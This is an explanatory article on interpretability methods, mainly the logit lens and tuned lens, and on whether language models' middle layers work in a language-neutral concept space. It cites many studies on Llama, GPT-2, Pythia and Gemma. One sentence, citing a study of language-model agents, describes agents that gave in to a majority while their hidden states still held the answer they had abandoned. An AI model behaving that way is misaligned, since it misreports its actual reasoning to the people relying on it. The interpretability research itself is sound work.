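# Do language models reason in an abstract concept space in their middle layers? The logit lens, the tuned lens and the evidence around them

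## What is being claimed, and how a transformer's layers work

A language model produces text one small piece at a time. To produce each piece, it processes the text so far through a stack of layers, 16 in a small model and 80 in a large one. These layers work on long lists of numbers that nobody designed to be readable. Since 2020, researchers have had ways to turn the numbers back into words partway through the stack. In the middle layers they often find the right idea before the right word, and often in English even when neither the prompt nor the answer is in English. Some conclude that the middle layers work with concepts that belong to no language. Others suspect that the reading method itself produces part of these results.

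Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) give the standard example in *Do Llamas Work in English?* They prompted Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta, with four French words, each followed by its Chinese translation, and then with a fifth French word, "fleur". The model's last layer ranked the correct translation, 花, highest. The researchers then put the numbers from earlier layers through the model's output step as if they had come from the last layer, a procedure called the logit lens. The middle layers produced "flower", even though the prompt contained no English.

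What follows from this depends on what a layer does, and on what the output step does to whatever it receives.

### From tokens to hidden states

A model takes in tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments. Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Some words are single tokens and others are split into several, and the proportion varies widely by language. All the Chinese words that Wendler and colleagues chose were single tokens, but only 13% of their Russian words were. A method that reports its findings as single tokens is therefore easier to apply to some languages than to others.

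The model first swaps each token for a vector, a list of *d* numbers that it learned in training. In the smallest Llama-2, *d* is 4,096. From then on the model holds one such vector for every position in the text, and each layer alters it. The vector as it stands after a given layer is the **hidden state** for that position; papers also call it the residual stream, the activation or the latent. Wendler and colleagues write the alteration like this, with $i$ for the position and $\ell$ for the layer:

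$$h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + f_\ell\left(h_1^{(\ell-1)}, \dots, h_i^{(\ell-1)}\right)$$

The plus sign matters most because it means that a layer computes an update, $f_\ell$, and adds it to what was already there. The update at position $i$ can depend only on that position and earlier ones.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) breaks the update into two steps. The attention step multiplies vectors from the current and earlier positions by learned matrices, takes a weighted sum of the results and adds it to the current hidden state. This is how any information about "fleur" reaches the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce the Chinese word. The feed-forward step then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number,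 multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the hidden state.

Since every layer adds its output to the hidden state, the hidden state after layer $\ell$ is the original token vector plus all the updates so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that layers communicate through this sum, and that whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later one removes it. The vectors for input and output tokens mostly occupy a fairly small fraction of the available dimensions, which leaves the rest free for other information. So a hidden state halfway up may hold traces of the input word, facts about the context, material that only a later layer will need, and an early prediction of the next token, all in the same 4,096 numbers. Reading out that prediction tells you little about the other information.

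### From the last hidden state to a word

Before each of the two steps, and once more after the last layer, the model rescales the vector. Llama-2 does it with the method from *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries:

$$\mathrm{norm}(h) = g \odot \frac{h}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} h_k^2}}$$

Here $g$ is a learned list of weights, one per entry, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Models such as GPT-2 use an older variant that also subtracts the mean. In both variants, doubling every number in $h$ would leave the result unchanged, because the result depends on the hidden state's direction but not its length.

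Then comes the **unembedding matrix**, $U$. It has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and each row is *d* numbers long. Multiplying it by the normalised final hidden state gives one score per token, the logit:

$$z = U\,\mathrm{norm}\left(h_i^{(L)}\right)$$

with $L$ for the last layer. A token scores high when its row points in roughly the same direction as the hidden state. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

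$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

Because of the exponential, a modest lead in logits becomes a large lead in probability. If 花 has a logit of 9 and "flower" a logit of 6, 花 is about twenty times as probable. A token can therefore have a probability near zero even when its logit is only somewhat below the leading token's.

Hidden states have the same number of entries at every layer, so $U$ can turn any of them, not just the last, into a ranking of vocabulary tokens. Even if a hidden state encoded the idea of a flower without using any language, the output step would still return words in some language, so finding "flower" in the middle layers does not settle much by itself.

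"Middle layers" means the layers between those that assemble the input and those that settle the output token. Their location differs by model. In the 80-layer Llama-2, Wendler and colleagues found that English dominates in layers 41 to 70. *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) reports that in Google's 34-layer Gemma 3 4B, the content of a translation can first be transferred between runs at layer 17, and the specific non-English target language is determined around layer 24.

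### Four claims in one sentence

The statement "the model reasons in a concept space" combines several claims. It helps to consider them separately, because evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

1. *Content is readable early.* Some method recovers the right idea from a middle-layer hidden state before the model has settled its output token. Correct readings that disappear on control inputs count in favour. It counts against the claim if the method supplies the content itself, through its own training or through a standing preference for certain words.
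2. *Content is shared.* A sentence and its translation, or a description and a picture of the same thing, produce the same hidden state or at least the same component of one. It counts in favour if translations resemble each other much more than unrelated sentences do. If unrelated sentences turn out equally alike, the resemblance means nothing.
3. *Content is separable from language.* One can change the language and leave the meaning alone, or the other way round. The best support would be an edit to the hidden state that turns a Chinese answer into a French answer with the same meaning. If every edit that moves the language also damages the meaning, the claim is in trouble.
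4. *Content serves as a step in reasoning.* Later layers take it as an intermediate result and compute something further from it. Replacing the content should then change the final answer in the way the replacement implies. If one can erase it and the answer stays put, it was not a step.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper, makes a case for the reasoning claim and introduces another reading method, the Jacobian lens. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the example of "France" in a summary of the work. Once that concept is active inside the model, the model can use it to produce the country's capital, currency or continent. If France is an intermediate result, swapping in another country should change all three answers.

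Being able to read a model's predictions before its final layer does not imply that the model represents different languages in a shared way. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained mostly on English text, is an example. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe the original logit-lens finding that when GPT-2's hidden states are decoded layer by layer, the predictions converge fairly steadily on the final answer. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) measured how much English and Mandarin text have in common inside several models, beyond what shuffled pairs of texts show. The excess was close to zero for GPT-2 and higher for the multilingual Llama and Qwen models. GPT-2's result is unsurprising, since it saw so little Mandarin in training.

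A model may also use representations shared across languages without reasoning. Wendler and colleagues had Llama-2 repeat a word in the same language. In most of the languages they tried, the English equivalent still appeared in the intermediate layers, though less clearly than in translation (in Chinese, the Chinese word's probability rose together with the English word's or before it). If this reflects a shared representation of meaning, the model uses it even when it only has to copy a word. They suggest that recognising a copying task may itself require some semantic processing, which is possible, but that would still be much less than a chain of inference.

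The features that can be read from a hidden state can be a poor guide to what affects the model's output. Qian and Scherrer used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a hidden state into a small number of more interpretable features. Features that distinguish closely related target languages showed up clearly in later layers of Gemma, but changing the hidden state at the end of the prompt did not change the output language. An earlier signal that pushes the model toward English had a strong effect, but no set of features reproduced it.

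### Three pictures that fit "flower"

At least three rather different machines would produce an English word on the way from "fleur" to 花.

The simplest account is that the model works as a translator. It turns the French into English, does any work needed in English, and turns the result into Chinese. This is the popular version; Wendler and colleagues quote a news report saying that the machine "thinks in English and translates the conversation at the last moment into Estonian". Researchers hold versions of it too. *LinguaMap* (2026) sums up earlier findings as an internal "English-thinking" phenomenon.

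Wendler and colleagues prefer a different account, in which the middle layers hold concepts rather than English words, and these concepts lie nearer to English than to other languages. English made up 89.7% of Llama-2's training text and Chinese 0.13%, so the row of the unembedding matrix for "flower" may well be better aligned with the flower concept than the row for 花. The output step would then rank "flower" first even though the hidden state is not the English word. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) describes the general proposal as three stages: the model maps the input into a shared concept space, processes it there, and maps the result out to the target language.

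The model may instead have no common space and keep a separate representation for each language. These representations could still resemble one another because the languages describe the same world, just as two separate maps of a city have the same layout even when their street names are in different languages.

Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, report results that fit this last picture. They averaged the hidden states of each sentence in Llama 3.2 1B, a model with 16 layers, and checked whether the average was closest to the centre of the sentence's own language. At layer 8, in the middle of the network, it was for 98% or 99% of Portuguese, Spanish and French sentences. A representation is language-neutral if it is the same for a given meaning in every language. The hidden state as a whole is therefore not language-neutral,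 but part of it could be. Suppose the hidden state is roughly a sum $c + l$, where $c$ encodes the meaning and $l$ the language. Sentences would then cluster by language because of $l$, even if $c$ were identical across languages. The finding shows that the middle of the network still encodes the language, which is compatible with a shared concept space.

Similarity between hidden states can also mislead by suggesting that a model reasons in English. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a study of Korean, found that hidden states for Korean and Chinese inputs become highly similar to those for English in early layers, and concluded that the model maps them onto English and then reasons mainly in English. But similarity is symmetric, so it doesn't show whether the Korean states moved toward the English ones or both moved to a region specific to neither language.

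The three pictures lead to different predictions. French has "banque" for the institution and "rive" for the side of a river, while English uses "bank" for both. If a model translating from French to Chinese passed through the English word, it should sometimes confuse the two meanings, unless it kept extra information alongside the word. If it used concepts that merely lie near English, there would be no reason to expect this confusion. If each language had its own separate representation, later layers set up for Chinese should do badly with a hidden state taken from a French prompt.

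### What each kind of evidence can reach

Lens readings turn a hidden state into a ranking of tokens, so they give direct evidence about whether content is readable. An unexpected language in the ranking hints that content is shared across languages, but it doesn't show that later layers use that content. Similarity measurements compare the hidden states of translations without converting them to tokens. They can support the claim that content is shared, but they don't show what the shared part is for. To test separability or reasoning, researchers have to intervene. In activation patching, they copy a hidden state from one run of the model into another and observe how the output changes. *When Meanings Meet* credits a cross-lingual version of this method with causally demonstrating language-neutral concept spaces. Patching shows what later layers can use, though not necessarily what they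 use in an ordinary run.

Circuit studies trace which internal components feed which others. In principle, they can test both whether languages share representations and whether the model reasons with them. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) trained a series of models on different language mixtures and found nearly identical representations across languages, with language-specific decoding emerging in later layers. This is hard to reconcile with a separate set of representations for each language. However, the tracing relies on an imperfect approximation of parts of the model that is easier to interpret. Qian and Scherrer note that their own analysis cannot detect anything their autoencoders fail to reconstruct.

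Different methods can also give different results for the same hidden states. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied the logit lens and a purely geometric method to one set of non-English questions. Between half and three quarters of the way through the layers, the logit lens assigned more probability to English, while the geometric method assigned more to the languages involved in the task. They think the two methods capture different aspects of the processing. Studies that disagree about which language a model "works in" may therefore both have measured correctly.

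## The logit lens: reading a middle layer with the model's output matrix

The logit lens runs a model's output step on a hidden state from before the last layer. It needs no training, because the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix $U$ are already parts of the model. For position $i$ and layer $\ell$, one normalises the hidden state, multiplies it by $U$ and applies the softmax:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}\left(h_i^{(\ell)}\right) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(U\,\mathrm{norm}\left(h_i^{(\ell)}\right)\right)$$

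At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's actual output. Researchers usually apply it at every layer and show the top tokens in a grid, with the text along the bottom and the layers stacked above it.

The method's main assumption is easier to see if one writes the last hidden state as an earlier one plus all the later updates:

$$h_i^{(L)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} u_i^{(k)}$$

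Here $u_i^{(k)}$ is the update from layer $k$. The model normalises this sum and multiplies it by $U$. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* points out that the logit lens does the same with the first term alone, which amounts to setting every later update to zero. A reading at layer 20 of a 32-layer model is therefore what the model would output if its last 12 layers added nothing to the hidden state. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes the logit lens as a special case of the Jacobian lens, which multiplies the hidden state by a matrix that estimates the effect of the later layers. In the logit lens, the matrix is the identity.

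It isn't obvious that a model with a third of its layers switched off should produce sensible words. In GPT-2 it often does.

### GPT-2 in 2020

The name "logit lens" comes from nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* (2020), a post about GPT-2 on the forum LessWrong. A few months earlier, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020) had done nearly the same thing in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* with BERT, a model that learns by filling in missing words. They fed each of BERT's hidden layers directly to its output layer and got the input sentence back. GPT-2 learns to predict the next token, so its output step should return a guess about that token rather than the current one.

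nostalgebraist used the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, 1,600 numbers per hidden state and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and had it read the abstract of the paper on its successor, GPT-3. The very early layers gave either nonsense or shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech. Better guesses followed. After "GPT-3, an", intermediate layers proposed "enormous" and "massive". After "aut" they proposed "oreceptor" before the model settled on "oregressive". After "model with 175" they proposed "million", and the model ended on a comma, though the real next word was "billion". In most cases the token that eventually won already ranked high by the middle layers, even when it was not yet first.

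More surprisingly, the input token disappeared from the readings after a single layer. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens, so a reading taken before the first layer returns roughly the input token. Using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how poorly one probability distribution approximates another, nostalgebraist found that the reading after the first layer was already closer to the final output than to the input. The author had expected the readings to change gradually from resembling the input in the early layers to resembling the output in the late ones.

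This made it unclear how GPT-2 copies words from earlier in a text. One test text contains the phrase "when people say plasma" and then repeats it, stopping just before "plasma". GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma" as the next word, but the lens ranks it first only in the last few layers. If the input vanishes after layer one, the model must be keeping "plasma" somewhere that the lens doesn't show.

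Commenters pointed out that KL divergence is asymmetric and is not a distance, so the picture of the model jumping away from its input and then moving smoothly towards its output was misleading. When nostalgebraist measured from the input instead, the jump was much smaller but still there. Input tokens often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of 50,000, and the first "plasma" was preserved strikingly well. This led nostalgebraist to guess that early layers preserve rare or surprising tokens, but "G" and "PT" were just as new to their passage, and GPT-2 preserved them poorly, a problem nostalgebraist acknowledged. Another commenter thought the jump was to be expected, because before the first layer the model can predict only from the current word, and the first layer brings in hundreds of words of context. That seems right to me, since it explains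 a large change without assuming that the input is lost.

The post also explains why the lens might work. Each layer adds to its input, so it can easily learn to leave the hidden state mostly unchanged. Training also penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Both tend to keep the layers in a common format, but nothing guarantees one. nostalgebraist describes a model that does the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates its vectors at each layer. It would lose no information and give the same answers, but the logit lens would return gibberish.

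Belrose and colleagues later found some support for the idea that layers make small changes. They tested Pythia 6.9B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, by disabling its 32 layers one at a time. Only the first layer was crucial, and disabling any other barely hurt the model's predictions. This fits the large change that nostalgebraist saw at the first layer of GPT-2. But the result only partly supports the lens, because the lens disables all the later layers together.

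### What the output matrix cannot see

A toy model with three numbers per hidden state and two tokens shows what a reading can miss. Let the row of $U$ for "flower" be (1, 0, 0) and the row for 花 be (0, 1, 0). Take the hidden state (2, 1, 5) and ignore normalisation for the moment. The logits are

$$z_{\text{flower}} = 1\cdot 2 + 0\cdot 1 + 0\cdot 5 = 2, \qquad z_{花} = 0\cdot 2 + 1\cdot 1 + 0\cdot 5 = 1$$

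and the softmax turns them into 73% for "flower" and 27% for 花. The third number contributes nothing to either. Yet the squared length of the hidden state is 4 + 1 + 25 = 30, and 25 of those 30 units lie on the third axis. The lens gives a fairly confident reading from a sixth of the vector.

Suppose the next layer uses the third number and adds (0, 5, −5) to the hidden state. The hidden state becomes (2, 6, 0), and the model outputs 花 with 98% probability. The earlier reading of "flower" was calculated correctly, but the answer was determined by the third number, whose axis has no token.

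Some published formulas leave out normalisation, including the one in Barez, Wu and colleagues' survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). If we put it back into the example, with all the learned weights equal to 1, the hidden state (2, 1, 5) gives probabilities of 58% and 42%. If the 5 were 0, they would be 68% and 32%. The third axis still doesn't affect which token is more likely, but a large value there brings the two probabilities closer together.

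Real models have something close to this axis. A vocabulary of 50,257 tokens gives the unembedding matrix far more rows than a hidden state has entries, so hardly any direction is exactly perpendicular to all the rows, but some come close. A singular value decomposition finds these by sorting the directions of the hidden state by how strongly the unembedding matrix amplifies them. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) applied this method to a GPT-2 with 768 numbers per hidden state and found that the amplification falls sharply to almost zero at around the 755th direction. Certain neurons write almost only to the directions beyond that point. They lengthen the hidden state without directly changing the logits, much as the 5 does in the toy example.

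A reader of the 2020 post suggested that GPT-2 might store its input in parts of the space with little relevance to the output. nostalgebraist doubted that such parts existed, because the model has only 1,600 numbers to describe 50,000 tokens and ignoring some of those numbers seemed wasteful. Such parts do exist, at least in the smaller GPT-2, but the work on confidence neurons doesn't settle whether "plasma" is stored there.

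Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, studied the part of the hidden state that the logit lens is most likely to miss. Following Cancedda, a 2026 paper, *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, calls the 5% of directions that are least amplified the "dark space". These directions carry signals that let a token act as an attention sink, a position that receives a lot of attention from later ones. The model's predictions stayed good when Cancedda suppressed large parts of the rest of the spectrum, as long as these signals were left intact. According to *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, the marker at the start of a text lies almost entirely in the dark space, so it can receive attention without disturbing the prediction.

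The dark space has other uses too. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found features aligned with the weakest directions. Removing these features changed how spread out the model's predictions were, in some cases by much more than a random baseline. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that the least amplified directions matter more than their size suggests, even in the final hidden state. So parts of the hidden state that the lens barely registers can still affect the model's predictions.

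### Failures and bias

The lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2. In 2021 nostalgebraist added a note to the post about trying it on models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, including GPT-Neo, an open model family from EleutherAI. It extracted little of use from GPT-Neo. The remedy was to keep the model's last layer and drop only the layers in between:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}^{\mathrm{ext}}\left(h^{(\ell)}\right) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(U\,\mathrm{norm}\left(h^{(\ell)} + f_L\left(h^{(\ell)}\right)\right)\right)$$

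where $f_L$ is the update that the last layer computes when it receives the earlier hidden state. This helps if the last layer does some final reformatting that the unembedding matrix depends on. But the last layer then has to work on a kind of input it never saw in training. Belrose and colleagues call the repair only partially successful. On one passage, GPT-Neo-2.7B gave no interpretable readings before layer 21.

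They found other failures in BLOOM, a large multilingual model, and in OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half the layers of both, the top token was often the *input* token and not a plausible continuation. In GPT-2, by contrast, the readings almost never looked like the input. Someone who had started with OPT might have concluded that transformers keep representing the current word through most of their layers. It is hard to know how much of this difference comes from the models' processing and how much from how well their middle layers match their output matrices.

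Even where the readings look sensible, the lens may prefer certain tokens whatever the text. Belrose and colleagues measured this by averaging. Let $\bar p(v)$ be the probability that the model's final output gives to token $v$, averaged over every position in a large sample of text, and let $\bar q_\ell(v)$ be the same average for the lens at layer $\ell$. The bias is the KL divergence between the two averages:

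$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\bar p \,\|\, \bar q_\ell\right) = \sum_v \bar p(v)\,\log_2 \frac{\bar p(v)}{\bar q_\ell(v)}$$

For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, this measure came to about 4 to 5 bits. Each bit is a factor of two, so the lens gives tokens 16 to 32 times too little probability, on a geometric average weighted towards the tokens the model favours. The same measure between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B is 0.0068 bits, a difference of about half a percent. Overall word frequencies are therefore far closer between these two models, which differ 75-fold in size, than between GPT-Neo's output and its middle layers read through this lens.

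Low bias alone doesn't make a lens good, since a method that ignored the text and always returned the model's average output would have no bias and be useless. Bias measures whether a lens consistently favors some tokens over others, which matters when interpreting its readings across layers. Belrose and colleagues object to treating these readings as a belief that the model revises as evidence comes in, because a rational agent's beliefs shouldn't move in a predictable direction. If the lens always underrates the same tokens in the middle layers, their probability will predictably rise later, and part of the apparent change in belief is only the bias shrinking.

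In the "fleur" example, a fixed preference for particular tokens can't explain why the lens shows the right word for one prompt after another. A preference for English tokens as a group might still affect which language that word appears in.

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, show that the logit lens underrates common tokens in early layers. They cut off Wikipedia passages at random points, gave them to GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, and sorted the top token at each layer by how common it is in English. In the early layers, the lens mostly returned tokens from outside the thousand most common, even though the ten most common alone make up about a third of Pythia's final predictions. They think the lens fails to decode early layers, and that a failed reading usually lands on a rare token because there are tens of thousands of them. This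 fits the 2020 post, which mentions early readings such as "Garland" that had nothing to do with the text. An odd, specific word in an early layer is therefore suspect. The readings become more faithful with depth.

Part of the trouble is that hidden states change format from layer to layer, which the tuned lens tries to correct.

### Newer models

The lens requires access to a model's weights, so most published tests use open models. Software is no longer much of an obstacle. *LogitLens4LLMs* (Wang, 2025) extended the method to Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 and automated separate readings of attention and feed-forward outputs. The readings vary a good deal.

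*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) studied how models choose between a factual answer and a counterfactual one. In Llama 3.1 8B, the lens showed almost nothing about either answer for the first 15 layers, then a slow rise until layer 20. The last layer contributed about half of both answers' final logits, which is a problem for a method that sets that layer's update to zero. Pythia 6.9B, a model of similar size, showed activity earlier. The paper leaves open whether Llama processes the answers later or the lens fails to detect earlier processing.

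*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa, a practical use of the lens, on ten models from the Llama, Pythia, Mistral, OLMo and Qwen families. DoLa compares the final prediction with a reading from an earlier layer and boosts the tokens that gained probability in between. The method relies on factual knowledge building up gradually across layers, so that a true answer gains more than a false one. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, DoLa raised the original Llama 7B from 26% to 32% on the strictest measure. Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B didn't improve on that measure, and Qwen 2 7B fell from 39% to 37%. In the readings, right and wrong answers both stayed at low probability and then rose sharply at the same layer. This may explain the weak results, since the earlier layers provided little contrast.

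The layer at which readings become useful also differs between models on the same task. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) applied the lens to two models that take speech as input. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the lens's accuracy reached 40% in the middle layers and climbed further from layer 21. In Kimi-Audio, it was zero until layer 19 and then rose steeply. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) asked models to label news as real or fake with one of two letters. In the middle layers, the top token was often an ordinary word instead, and the useful signal appeared in the upper layers. The study doesn't test whether these words, which are noise when measuring confidence in an answer, might reveal concepts.

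Results also depend on how far down the ranking one looks. *Silent Dissent* (2026) studied language-model agents that had given in to a majority, and searched their hidden states for an intermediate answer that followed from the premise they had abandoned. In Google's Gemma, the logit lens ranked this answer above a control but mostly outside the top 100 tokens, so a grid of top tokens would usually have missed it. In Qwen3.6-27B, the logit lens detected the answer about as well as the Jacobian lens at layer 62, close to the output. Elsewhere, which lens did better depended on the model and the measure.

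### What a reading licenses

If the logit lens returns "flower" for a prompt about flowers but not for unrelated prompts, that is good evidence that the hidden state contains information about flowers and that the lens can decode it. This supports the claim that content is readable early. Barez and colleagues argue that a decoded token shows at most that the information can be recovered from the hidden state, and that the lens does not test what role the information plays in the model's computation.

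A failed reading is weaker evidence than a successful one. Kongmanee (2025), in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, notes that the right answer may still be decodable at a layer where the lens performs poorly. Another method may find it, as the model with rotated layers shows. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that later layers may overwrite the top token, and that information the model relies on may never reach the top of the ranking.

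*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) found that the correct answer can be readable with the logit lens even when the model gives a different one. It tested base versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and examined the questions they got wrong. The correct answer was readable in 26.8% to 33.4% of those failures, depending on the model. A control with randomised labels gave 11.5% to 13.5%, so chance accounts for some of these cases but not most of them.

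## The tuned lens: correcting each layer before reading it

The logit lens applies the model's output step to every layer, although the model itself only uses that step on the last one. The tuned lens adds a learned map for each layer, which converts that layer's hidden states into the form the output step expects before applying it. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* introduced the method and tested it on models with up to 20 billion parameters, where it matched the model's final output much better than the logit lens did. However, matching the final output doesn't show what a middle layer represents, and the training may make the tuned lens less useful for testing whether a concept space exists.

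### Why one readout does not fit every layer

Setting all the later updates to zero would do little damage if those updates averaged out to zero. They may not. If the later layers add roughly the same vector to every hidden state, whatever the text, the model can come to rely on it as a constant, and a hidden state without it is unlike anything the output step handled in training. Belrose and colleagues therefore begin by adding a learned constant $b_\ell$ in place of the missing updates:

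$$\mathrm{LogitLens}\left(h^{(\ell)} + b_\ell\right)$$

Another difficulty is that a few entries of the hidden state vary far more than the rest, but only at some layers. In Pythia 12B, two such entries appear at layer 4 and dominate the variation. When the hidden state is normalised, a single huge entry shrinks all the others and flattens the probabilities, as the third number did in the toy example. Deleting these entries doesn't solve the problem, because models can depend on them heavily.

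The rest of the hidden state changes too. For each layer, Belrose and colleagues calculated a covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies across texts and which entries rise and fall together. They compared the matrices $C_1$ and $C_2$ of two layers with

$$\frac{\langle C_1, C_2\rangle_F}{\|C_1\|_F\,\|C_2\|_F}$$

The numerator multiplies the matrices entry by entry and sums the results. The denominator cancels their overall size, so the value is 1 when the matrices are the same apart from scale. With the two outliers removed, the similarity between layers of Pythia 12B fell smoothly as the distance between them grew. This is **representational drift**, in which different layers may represent the same feature differently. The covariance often changes abruptly at the last layer, whose format is the one the unembedding matrix fits.

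A change in covariance doesn't prove that "flower" has moved to a new direction, since layers might just be adding new material. Correcting for a change of format improves the readings, which is better evidence that the format does change.

### The map and its training

The full correction multiplies the hidden state by a learned matrix before adding the constant:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell\left(h^{(\ell)}\right) = \mathrm{LogitLens}\left(A_\ell h^{(\ell)} + b_\ell\right)$$

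$A_\ell$ is a *d* × *d* matrix, so each entry of the corrected vector can combine all the entries of the original. Such a matrix can undo a rotation, so the right $A_\ell$ would make nostalgebraist's rotated GPT-2 readable again.

The unembedding matrix stays the same throughout. With the dimensions of the smallest Llama-2, $A_\ell$ would have about 17 million entries, while a separate unembedding matrix for each layer would have 131 million. Belrose and colleagues tried training a new unembedding matrix, but it needed considerably more training and often gave worse predictions.

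Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final distribution $p$ and the lens's distribution $q_\ell$, averaged over many positions in many texts:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p \,\|\, q_\ell\right)\right]$$

Training doesn't change the model. The map is trained to match the model's own prediction rather than the next word in the text. When GPT-2 predicts a comma after "model with 175" and the text continues with "billion", training pulls the map towards the comma. A map trained on the real next words might learn things about language that the model doesn't know, and its readings would then partly describe the map rather than the model.

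At the start of training, $A_\ell$ is the identity matrix and $b_\ell$ is zero, so the tuned lens is identical to the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens in total, with a small penalty on large weights. Where they could, they used text held back from the model's training, and they tested on another 16.4 million tokens. Training a full set of maps took less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

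### How much better the readings are

The usual measure of prediction here is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty as the model's prediction. Tuned-lens readings had lower perplexity than logit-lens readings in every case and much less bias. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, they also became interpretable at layers where the logit lens had failed. In BLOOM 560M, the improvement appeared whether or not the readout kept the model's last layer, so the learned map does something that nostalgebraist's earlier repair didn't.

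Applying a map trained at one layer to another layer is more informative than comparing the tuned lens with an untrained method, since a method trained to imitate the final output should imitate it better. Belrose and colleagues call the resulting increase in prediction loss the transfer penalty. In Pythia 12B, the penalty was low for nearby layers. Its Spearman correlation with covariance similarity, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1, was −0.78. Layers with similar statistics can share a map, which fits the account of drift. But both quantities also depend on how far apart two layers are, so the correlation alone can't show that covariance determines how well a map transfers. Maps trained on layers with the two outlier entries did worse on layers without them than the other way round.

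The maps also transfer between related models. Vicuna 13B is a chat model made by further training LLaMA 13B. A lens trained only on LLaMA, combined with Vicuna's unembedding matrix, did about as well as a lens trained on Vicuna when tested on a dataset of conversations. On general web text, it was at most 0.3 bits per byte worse. The further training apparently changed the format of the hidden states very little.

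Results on other models vary more. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) trained tuned lenses on 100 million tokens and scored how well each lens could read off answers, such as those to geography questions. At layer 27 of a Qwen model, the score rose from 0.002 with the logit lens to 0.576 with the tuned lens. At layer 22 of the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B, it rose from 0.260 to 0.698, but the tuned lens didn't fix the reading at Gemma's last layer.

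On images, the correction can make readings less interpretable. *LatentLens* (2026) trained tuned lenses on the positions where a language model receives pieces of an image, using the same target, the model's final output. With the language model OLMo and the image encoder CLIP, more of the readings from early layers became interpretable, but at layers 24 to 31 the share of interpretable readings fell by 31 to 44 percentage points. The training set was small, about 1.15 million image positions, which may have contributed. It may also matter that the model has no real next word to predict in the middle of an image, which makes its final output there a poor target.

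### Do the directions that matter to the lens matter to the model?

A trained map can rely on features that correlate with the model's output but that the model does not use. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues developed **causal basis extraction**, which finds the directions in a hidden state that most affect the lens and then removes them from the model.

1. Pick a direction $v$ of length 1 and erase it from the hidden state by setting the component along $v$ to its average $\bar h$ over the dataset:

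$$r(h, v) = h + v v^\top\left(\bar h - h\right)$$

2. Measure how much this changes the lens's output. The influence of $v$ is the average KL divergence between the readings before and after:

$$\sigma(v) = \mathbb{E}_h\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h,v))\right)\right]$$

where $f$ is the lens.

3. Search for the direction with the greatest influence.
4. Search again, allowing only directions perpendicular to those already found, and repeat.
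5. Erase each of these directions from the model's actual hidden states, run the remaining layers as usual, and measure how much the final output changes.

The first step uses the average instead of zero because a component might never equal zero in practice. A component that always equals 50 carries no information about the text, but setting it to zero might still ruin the prediction.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model correlated at 0.89. No direction had a strong influence on the lens but a weak one on the model, as some would if the lens relied on spurious features. However, the model was more sensitive than the lens. Even the least influential directions changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits, so the model uses some information that barely affects the lens's output.

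Changing a layer can have a large effect on both the lens's output and the model's final output, but shift them in different ways. To check for this in Pythia 160M, Belrose and colleagues took the ten most influential directions at each layer and replaced their content with content from an unrelated text. They then compared how the probabilities shifted in the lens and in the final output. The shifts were more alike in later layers, and at every layer they were somewhat more alike for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

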